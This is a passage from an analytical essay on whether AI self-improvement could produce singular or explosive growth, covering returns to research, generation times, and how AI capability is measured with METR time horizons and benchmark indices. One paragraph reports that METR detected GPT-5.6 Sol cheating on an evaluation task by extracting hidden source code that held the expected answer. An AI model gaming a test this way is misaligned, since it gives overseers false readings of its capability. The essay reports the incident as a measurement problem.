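| Ratio λ/β | Each further doubling takes | Time for a 1,000-fold gain (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11% longer | 17 |
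| 1 | the same time | 10 |
| 1.2 | 3.4% less time | 8.6 |
| 3.6 | 36% less time | 2.7 |

Before automation, the same gain would have taken 80 months. Even at the lowest ratio, it takes less than a year and a half, although progress slows after the initial jump. At the median ratio, acceleration saves only about six weeks compared with steady growth. A forecast of very fast progress can therefore be right even if the claim about r is wrong, provided software is far enough from its limits and the initial jump is that large.

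The size of the initial jump is uncertain, though. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper points out that half the inputs to one part of the forecast are guesses by five laboratory employees, and worries that readers will mistake the model's formality for evidence. Davidson and Houlden also write that their paper and an earlier Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson both draw heavily on the same estimates of the ratio, by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. The earlier paper's conclusion that an explosion is plausible therefore does not independently support Davidson and Houlden's.

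An estimate for software alone can also miss feedback from other parts of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

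Two sectors can produce an explosion together even if neither would alone. Suppose software and chips each have λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8. If only one of them improves, r is 0.7 and growth slows. If they improve in step, doubling both makes AI labour four times as large, so λ counts twice, r becomes 1 + 1 − 0.8 = 1.2, and growth explodes.

In a simple simulation that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The result depends on the parameter values.

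### Scarce computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. More efficient software could multiply the number of AI researchers without adding chips for their experiments. Many of them might then spend most of their time waiting for results.

Suppose research input is labour raised to the power α times experimental computing power raised to the power 1−α. If only labour grows, λ in the formula becomes αλ, and

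r = 1 + αλ − β

With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, growth is singular only if α is above about 0.71. If labour and computing power matter equally, r is 0.85 and progress slows down. The outcome is worse if the two inputs cannot replace each other at all, because extra researchers add nothing once every chip is in use.

This objection also affects the historical estimates. AI laboratories hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused the progress. If much of it came from larger experiments, calculations that count only researchers exaggerate the returns to labour.

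One reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models to a given level of performance, so the number of experiments researchers can run grows along with A. This holds for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but not for ideas whose benefits appear only in the largest training runs, because each of those runs uses as much computing power as before.

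More capable AI systems might also choose better experiments and learn more from each one. A human team might run twenty tests to find a fault that a better researcher could find with two. Davidson and Houlden lower their estimate of returns to account for shortages of computing power, and raise it to account for AI becoming smarter over time. How much to raise it is especially uncertain, because nobody has observed how many experiments a researcher well above human ability could save.

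Other parts of research can create similar delays. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take a month and must happen in order. If AI does five of them 100 times as fast, the project takes just over five months instead of ten. Making AI another ten times as fast saves less than two days. If AI instead does nine of the steps 100 times as fast, the project takes a little over one month.

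Beyond a certain point, automating another step matters far more than improving AI at the steps it already does. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In the ten-step example, the greatest possible speed-up doubles each time the work left to people halves. Their answer to the bottleneck objection depends on whether automation can reach the last few steps, including those that involve building equipment or waiting for a physical process.

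### Why the length of each cycle matters

The equations for r treat improvement as continuous. In reality, an AI system helps to build a successor, which can contribute only after people or machines finish building it. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. Earlier models mostly left it out, but he finds that it determines whether growth can be singular.

Let Aₙ be the system's capability after n trips round the loop. Each trip adds an amount that depends on the current level:

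Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Capability stays finite after any finite number of trips, however fast f grows, because each trip adds a finite amount to a finite total. If f(A) is A², the continuous equation produces a hyperbola, but the step-by-step version grows only as a double exponential. If f(A) is e^A, capability grows as a tower of exponentials that gains one level per trip.

To turn trips into dates, Ord gives each one its own length, Tₙ. The total time for all of them is

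T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

If every trip takes at least some minimum time, such as a week, this sum is infinite. Only a finite number of trips fits between any two dates, so no singularity can occur.

Generation times that shrink towards zero may not be enough for an explosion. If they are one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, a thousand generations take about 7.5 years, a million take about 14.4, and the total eventually passes any limit. If they are one year, a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, infinitely many generations take less than 20 months. Ord calls the requirement that the sum be finite the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

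Capability must also grow beyond every finite level, which he calls the boundlessness condition. Adding the same amount on each trip meets this condition, as does adding 1, then a half, then a third and so on, because both totals grow without limit. Adding 1, then a half, then a quarter and so on does not meet it, because capability never rises more than 2 above its starting level.

By Ord's singularity theorem, growth is singular exactly when both conditions hold. Each is necessary because capability cannot become infinite in finitely many trips, or while it stays below a ceiling. Together they are sufficient because infinitely many trips then take place before a finite date and carry capability past every level.

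Even enormous gains per trip cannot produce a singularity if generation times shrink too slowly. Suppose the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2^A. Capability soon becomes extremely large, but there is no singularity. If the nth trip instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability, a singularity does occur after about a century. The first system would be far more powerful for nearly all of that time.

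The doubling time can shrink even if the Zeno condition does not hold. Suppose each generation takes six months and the gains are 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold. Each generation then contains twice as many doublings as the last, so the doubling time falls from six months to three months, six weeks and about three weeks. But each generation still takes six months, so growth is doubly exponential and capacity never becomes infinite in finite time.

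In Solomonoff's and Moravec's models, faster computers also shorten the time to the next generation, which avoids this barrier. According to Ord, Moravec found that infinitely many generations can fit in a finite time even if speed does not double with each one. If the first generation takes two years and the nth is n² times as fast as the first, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the nth is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite.

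In practice, generation times depend on more than the speed of thought. Ord's estimates range from decades for a successor to the machines that print the finest patterns on chips to months for better methods of training a new model. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, can take seconds. But if the model stays the same, useful changes to its scaffold would probably soon run out, and further progress would depend on the slower loops.

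Eth and Davidson considered whether AI could shorten training. If each system made the next one slightly faster to train and run, generation times would keep falling. Neither they nor Ord expects this to continue indefinitely, and Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely.

### Very fast growth without a singularity

Growth could become extremely fast even if there is a minimum time each generation must take. Suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, but none can take less than a month. Without the one-month minimum, capability would become infinite after 48 months. With it, capability doubles five times in the first 46.5 months and then doubles every month, which is about 4,000-fold growth a year.

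Once generation times stop shrinking, the kind of growth depends on how much each generation adds. If each adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. If each adds a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential, which Ord finds quite plausible. If the percentage keeps rising, growth remains superexponential but cannot become infinite in a finite time.

With a fixed percentage gain per trip, he expects four phases:

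| Phase | What limits progress | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Human research | the pace of human researchers | exponential |
| Takeover by AI | generation times, as they fall towards machine speed | superexponential |
| Full automation | the minimum generation time | much faster exponential |
| Approach to a ceiling | shrinking room for improvement | logistic |

The growth rate rises through the second phase, but more slowly towards the end as generation times approach their minimum. A hyperbola might fit the early part of this phase well and then predict far too much growth. The two exponential phases could look alike to someone who measured only whether the growth rate was constant, even though one might be ten or a hundred times as fast.

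Efficiency may reach its final ceiling long before intelligence does. In the software models, A measures how much AI labour the available chips can supply, so Ord describes the result as a labour explosion. He thinks this may understate what could happen, because the same AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. However, much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Unlimited computing power may not improve AI at tasks where nobody can reliably score the answers. Running a million copies of a system that judges such tasks poorly might not improve the judgements.

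Progress can also be rapid without any change in the curve's shape. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade of progress at the former human pace. Ord considers this potentially dangerous because safety work and society's ability to respond might not speed up as much.

### How much of the loop AI already runs

AI has contributed to its own development for about a decade, and Ord lists several examples. In 2016, researchers trained a neural network to find better ways to adjust the connections in other networks. In 2022, an AI system found a more efficient way to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), the main calculation in most AI models. By 2026, AI systems were also helping to write their successors' code and running experiments to improve other models.

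These examples show that parts of the loop work, but they don't measure r. A better way to multiply matrices raises efficiency once. It strengthens the loop only if the resulting AI systems find further improvements faster than people would have.

The share of code that AI writes is also a weak measure of acceleration. If writing code takes a fifth of a laboratory's research time, a system that wrote all of it instantly would make the research only 25% faster. The effect could be larger if faster coding led researchers to try experiments they would otherwise have skipped, or smaller if they spent the saved time checking for mistakes.

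Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and for the later stage that uses problems with checkable answers. If each generation still brought the same gain, shortening the generation time from a year to six months would double the rate at which improvements compound. Attributing that change to AI would also require data on how many researchers and chips the laboratories had added, since either could shorten the cycle without help from AI.

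## Whether measured AI capability follows the same curve

AI capability has no natural unit, unlike computing hardware, which can be measured in operations per second or per joule. Researchers give AI systems tasks, count the successes and convert the counts into a score. Their choice of conversion can determine whether progress looks like a straight line, an exponential or an S-curve.

### What more computation buys

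A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how bad its predictions are. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of the computation that goes into training:

L = aC^(−0.05)

A language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, follows L = aC^(−0.05), where L is the loss, C is the computation used in training and a is a constant. Researchers call relations of this kind scaling laws. Doubling C lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. Even if developers doubled their training compute every six months, the loss would take ten years to halve. Later scaling laws include a minimum loss, because no model could predict every word of a text.

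These are steeply diminishing returns, but a small drop in the error rate can make a big difference to long tasks. Suppose a task has many steps and any mistake ruins it. A system that gets 1% of steps wrong has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. Halving its error rate to 0.5% doubles that length to 138 steps. So if errors fell as a power of computation, the length of task a system could finish would rise as a power of computation. If computation grew exponentially, the same improvement would show up as an error rate levelling off towards zero and a task length growing exponentially.

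Real systems can detect and correct their mistakes, so the example is only a rough guide. Loss on ordinary text also differs from the error rate on useful work, and no scaling law determines how the two are related. The proposal that intelligence is the logarithm of effective compute uses one of several possible scales.

### Chess as a line, an exponential and an S-curve

The gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts the odds of one beating the other, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths.

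Suppose a program gains 100 points a year and starts 400 points behind a fixed opponent. The last column counts a draw as half a win.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of beating the opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 12 | 800 | 100 | 99% |
| 16 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

If a chess program's Elo rating rises linearly over time, its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially and its expected score follows a logistic curve. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and some papers contrast this with faster progress in other fields. Ord objects that the same progress would be exponential if those papers reported odds. He sees little agreement about which scale is more natural, or whether any scale is natural.

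### Why test scores level off

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a system gets right. Like the expected score in chess, this number starts near zero, rises while the tasks are about as hard as the system can manage, and flattens near 100%. It flattens whether or not capability has a ceiling, because the test has a fixed list of questions. A plateau below 100% doesn't necessarily show a ceiling either. If the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, even a perfect system will score only about 90%.

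Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, went through most of this curve in six months. The best AI system scored 0.5% around the time the puzzles were released in March 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the puzzles and 99.9% with software that rival developers could not use. The step from 0.5% to 62.7% is much larger in percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by about 330, while the step from 62.7% to 99.9% multiplies them by nearly 600.

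When models score near the maximum on a test, researchers write a harder one and scores start low again. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in November that covers fields from chip design to law, and the best model scored 12%. A chart of benchmark scores over several years is therefore a series of S-curves, whose spacing depends partly on when people publish new tests.

### METR's time horizon

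METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability in units of human time. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages their successful times. Each AI system then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

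log(p/(1−p)) = β(log h − log t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. This equation has the same form as the equation for chess ratings, with log h as the system's rating and log t as the task's. If the horizon grows exponentially, the system's rating rises linearly over time.

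OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when it came out in August 2025. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can work alone for two hours, or that it can do half of any job.

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and reported that the longest horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times, in days:

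| Tasks | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old set | 196 | 165 | 109 |
| New set | 196, using old estimates before 2023 | 131 | 89 |

A horizon that doubles every 207 days grows by a factor of 3.4 in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows by a factor of 17. Part of the difference comes from the tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old set of tasks and 59 times on the new set. These ratios imply a doubling time of 159 days on the old set and 109 days on the new one. METR considers the new set better but acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

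Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon, the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time, was doubling every 4.2 months. This horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives a doubling time of four months.

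By then the best models were too capable for the test to measure well. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of the tasks are that long. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, only five have times from people who completed them, and the other times are estimates. The uncertainty was large even at shorter lengths. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR's estimate was 320 minutes, with a 95% range from 170 to 729.

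Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored runs with cheating.

Human completion time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's equation assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve estimated from the data, which predicted held-out results better. On this curve, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30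 minutes but climbs almost steadily elsewhere. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Some of the fast growth since 2024 may come from crossing this flat stretch. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on METR's new tasks, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025. But growth stayed fast after horizons passed 30 minutes. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 113 days. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

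### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each test's difficulty together. When the best models get nearly full marks on one benchmark, harder benchmarks separate them. As with Elo ratings, the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary.

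Epoch found that the best score on the index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate was 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI calculated 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On this scale, progress looks like two straight lines, with the steeper one starting in 2024.

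The index and the time horizon largely measure the same progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) explains that, in the models METR measured, about five index points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, and at 16.4 points a year, every 111 days. These figures agree with the readings of about four months but don't independently confirm them, because the five-point rule comes from the same models.

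A single index also hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but on software benchmarks alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. Changing the mix of tasks can therefore reverse the order of the two models, while changing the scale would not.

### Four curves for the same record

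For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Since then, the exponential shape has held up better than the estimated doubling time. A horizon that started at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes and doubled every 207 days would have reached just under four hours by March 2026, but METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least four times that. Forecasters who followed the field closely also underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026, a researcher who later joined METR published predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), and a month later considered those for software engineering "much too conservative".

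Two exponentials with a break around 2024 fit better. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought very rapid progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only about two hours. The best models passed eight hours about six months later. One likely cause of the break is reasoning training, in which models practise working through problems step by step. OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024.

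There may have been another break in late 2025, at least at Anthropic. METR concluded from unpublished company data that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's own capability index, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

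Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate. The case for a faster rate depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year are only 17% above Epoch's 14, so the leading models as a group had sped up much less than Anthropic's.

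The best-known superexponential forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. One argument for superexponential growth is that someone who can manage a one-month project can usually manage a two-month one, so later doublings in task length may require fewer new skills than earlier ones. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the first five would take 16.4 months instead of 20, a difference that METR's wide margins of error could easily hide.

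*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter noted that the *AI 2027* curve required four hours by the end of 2025, and considered the gap strong evidence against the curve. Yet Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, only a few months late. By late 2026, however, the curve had AI systems completing tasks that take people months, whereas Benjamin Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's index, was 30 to 40 hours.

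Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the case for a logistic curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and placed its inflection point, where growth in minutes per year is fastest, on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they calculated these errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. In squared minutes, a 10% error on a 173-minute horizon counts about ten times as much as a twofold error on GPT-4's five-minute horizon. The S-curve therefore mainly had to match the last few models, and Ge and colleagues caution that the two fits are not directly comparable.

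A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so an inflection in mid-2025, when the best time horizons were around 100 minutes, implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released days after the last model in the fitted data, had a measured horizon of 289 minutes on METR's old tasks. That estimate was too uncertain to refute the curve by itself, but Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours. METR had declined to fit a logistic curve because, with data only from the early part of the curve, tiny changes produce very different ceilings.

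Ge and colleagues also propose a model that is harder to dismiss, in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. This is Smart's succession of technologies on a smaller scale. If several components grow at the same percentage rate at first, their product grows at the sum of their rates, and the overall growth rate falls by one component's share each time a component levels off.

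After its inflection point, a logistic component can at most double. Without a third component, the horizon should therefore have begun to flatten in the second half of 2026. METR's November update still found exponential improvement on tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America. Ge and colleagues say their aim was to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they did not present their model as a firm forecast.

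| Curve | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One exponential, doubling every 207 days | 3.8 hours by March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| Faster exponential since 2024, doubling every 89 days | about 22 hours by March 2026 | at least 16 hours, where the test stops being reliable |
| Superexponential, *AI 2027* | 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, then months by late 2026 | 4 hours in early 2026, then well below the curve |
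| Logistic, inflection in June 2025 | ceiling of just over 3 hours | about 12 hours by February 2026 |

### Tasks that a program cannot mark

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. However, performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. In one task, AI systems had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

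OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the share of the company's own research tasks that AI agents completed alone. From March to October, it rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two points gives a rough time horizon, the task length at which agents succeed at a given rate. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures require extending the curves far below two hours, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

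Naam gets the same 16 minutes for OpenAI in October, after adjusting for faulty tools and unclear instructions, and nine minutes for Google. Horizons inferred from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of that gap comes from whose working time is measured, because experts who know a project may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR times. This explains shorter horizons but not slower growth, and Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. The choice between the 50% and 80% horizons mattered little on METR's tasks, where both have grown at similar rates, but in OpenAI's research it determines whether progress looks fast or slow.

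### Singularities that belong to the measure

Like the average time between errors, a time horizon can become infinite once a system stops making mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that any mistake ruins a task, and that the error rate per step falls by one percentage point a year, from 4% to zero. The number of steps the system can finish half the time starts at 17, rises to 23, 34 and 69 over the next three years, and becomes infinite in the fourth. This is singular growth, even though the error rate fell at a steady pace. An accelerating time horizon is therefore not, by itself, evidence that AI is speeding up its own improvement.

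Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe such cases. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole gave an infinite value at its outer boundary, the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, which disappears in a different system of coordinates. The singularity at the centre is essential, because no change of coordinates removes it. Ord thinks METR's time horizon could become infinite in the harmless way, like a coordinate singularity. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computation.

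He calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Chess strength and Elo are similar, so if one became infinite on some date, the other would as well. Chess strength and expected score are not similar, because the score cannot exceed 100%. The following table shows the effect of converting a measure without an upper limit, such as odds or a time horizon.

| Feature of the original curve | After taking the logarithm | On a scale that ends at 100% |
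|---|---|---|
| Order of two systems | stays | stays |
| Time between two given levels | stays | stays |
| Approach to a finite ceiling | stays | stays |
| Infinity on a finite date | stays | becomes 100% on that date |
| Superexponential growth | may disappear | disappears |
| Constant percentage growth | becomes a straight line | becomes a levelling curve |
| Date of an inflection point | may move or disappear | may move or appear |

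Taking the logarithm twice turns doubly exponential growth into a straight line. The conversions in the table preserve ceilings, but the reverse conversions may not. For example, a percentage that levels off at 100% can become odds that rise forever.

Claims about acceleration depend especially on the choice of scale, because they usually compare progress at different levels of capability. Anthropic's models gained index points 1.9 times as fast as they had earlier, which means their odds of success on a given task were multiplying about twice as fast. On a scale that gave less weight to gains at the top, the same models might show no acceleration. But the time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview, 13 months, does not depend on the scale.

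## How to tell saturation from takeoff while it is happening

Even with a good measure and careful records, the early part of a growth curve contains little information about how the growth will end. Forecasters can still learn something from it if they know how large their errors are and study what is causing the growth.

### How close a ceiling must be before it shows

A logistic curve falls below its initial exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential, which puts it only about 15% of a doubling time behind.

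In practice the gap is even harder to see, because forecasters don't know the original exponential and have to estimate it from the same data. The slowdown makes the fitted curve slightly less steep, which hides part of the gap. The following table assumes ten perfectly accurate measurements, spaced one initial doubling time apart, with the last taken at the level in the first column.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap below the original exponential | Gap between the last point and a fitted exponential | Wait until half the ceiling (initial doubling times) |
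|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.4% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 4% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 11% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 22% | 0 |

If each measurement is typically off by 10%, a 4% gap is too small to detect. The gap is still about the size of a typical error at a quarter of the ceiling, only two doublings below it.

Estimates of the ceiling itself are worse. Modis's *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* reports a study he did with Alain Debecker, in which they fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. They measured how the errors in the ceiling, growth rate and midpoint depended on the noise and on how much of the curve the data covered. Their rule of thumb applies when the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%. By then growth has already passed its fastest point, so the rule is of little use for predicting when the slowdown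 will begin.

Early estimates of a logistic curve's ceiling are poor because the percentage growth rate has fallen only slightly, so a small error in measuring the fall changes the estimate a lot. The proportion by which the rate has fallen since the start equals the share of the ceiling reached. Suppose a forecaster can measure that fall to within five percentage points. If the rate has fallen by 50%, the ceiling is between 1.8 and 2.2 times the present level. If it has fallen by 10%, the ceiling is between 6.7 and 20 times the present level. If it has fallen by 4%, the ceiling is at least 11 times the present level, and there may be no ceiling at all.

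### Why the date of a singularity moves

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. When the growth rate has doubled, half of that time has passed, whatever the value of r. Growth rates measured at two known times are enough to estimate the singularity's date. If growth speeds up from 40% to 60% a year over five years, the singularity is then ten years away. If the second figure should have been 50%, it is 20 years away, and if it should have been 70%, less than seven.

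Bellina and colleagues warn that the estimated date depends heavily on the last observation. They write that Charlemagne, with data up to the year 800, would have expected a population singularity in 300 years, and that Napoleon would have expected one in 30. They seem to have misread von Foerster and colleagues, who gave 300 and 30 years as margins of error.

Suppose population follows a hyperbola with r = 2 that becomes infinite in 2027. A forecaster knows the exact population in AD 1 and has one later figure, which is wrong by 10%. If the forecaster plots 1 divided by population, the straight line through the two points reaches zero on the date they would predict for population becoming infinite.

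| Year of the later figure | Predicted date if it is 10% too low | Predicted date if it is 10% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2444 | 1779 |
| 1600 | 2089 | 1979 |
| 1800 | 2056 | 2004 |
| 1960 | 2035 | 2021 |

The forecasts improve only because population in the example stays on the hyperbola, unlike the real population.

When growth is exponential, the predicted date of a fitted singularity keeps getting later. If capacity doubles every two years and someone fits a hyperbola with r = 2 to its current level and growth rate, the singularity is always 2.9 years away. If growth is slowing, the wait gets longer. Under singular growth, the predicted date should stay roughly the same. Comparing new forecasts with old ones is therefore a useful check.

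A predicted date can also seem right by accident. Bellina and colleagues mention an earlier fit that placed a singularity in income per person at 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008. They consider this a coincidence. The curve predicted infinite income, not a recession.

### Plotting the growth rate against the level

A change in growth is hard to see on a chart of capacity over time, because each level depends on all the growth before it. It is easier to see on a plot of the percentage growth rate against capacity. Exponential growth gives a horizontal line, logistic growth gives a line that slopes down and reaches zero at the ceiling, and a hyperbola with r = 2 gives a line that slopes up. For other values of r, plotting the logarithms of both quantities gives a straight line with a slope of r − 1.

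The three series below begin at about 20 units and double roughly once a year at first. Each growth figure covers the year just ended.

| Year | Saturating: level | Growth | Exponential: level | Growth | Exploding: level | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.6 | | 20 | | 20.4 | |
| 1 | 38.5 | 96% | 40 | 100% | 41.7 | 104% |
| 2 | 74.1 | 93% | 80 | 100% | 87.0 | 109% |
| 3 | 137.9 | 86% | 160 | 100% | 190.5 | 119% |
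| 4 | 242.4 | 76% | 320 | 100% | 470.6 | 147% |

In the saturating series, the growth rate falls by one percentage point for every ten units of capacity. It is 76% at 242 units, so it would reach zero at about 1,000 units, the true ceiling. In the exploding series, the growth rate rises by one point for every ten units, and capacity becomes infinite after 5.6 years.

Real data are noisier, and small errors can change the estimated ceiling a lot. If the last level in the saturating series were measured 5% too high, growth in the final year would seem to be 85% instead of 76%, and a line through the first and last growth rates would put the ceiling at about 1,800. If the last level were measured 5% too low, the same method would put the ceiling at about 670. Averaging growth over several years reduces this noise, but it also makes changes take longer to show up.

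The method can still give an early warning. The growth rate of world population began to fall in the 1960s, about 25 years before the total fell below von Foerster's curve. But a falling growth rate alone is not enough to tell whether, for example, engineers are running out of possible improvements or their employers are spending less.

### Penalties, hidden data and breaks

A forecaster can compare several candidate curves with the Bayesian information criterion, the score with a penalty for extra parameters that Nagy and colleagues used. With ordinary random errors, the score is

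n log(S/n) + p log n

where n is the number of measurements, S is the sum of the squared errors and p is the number of parameters. A lower score is better. With ten measurements, an extra parameter is worthwhile only if it reduces the squared error by at least 21%.

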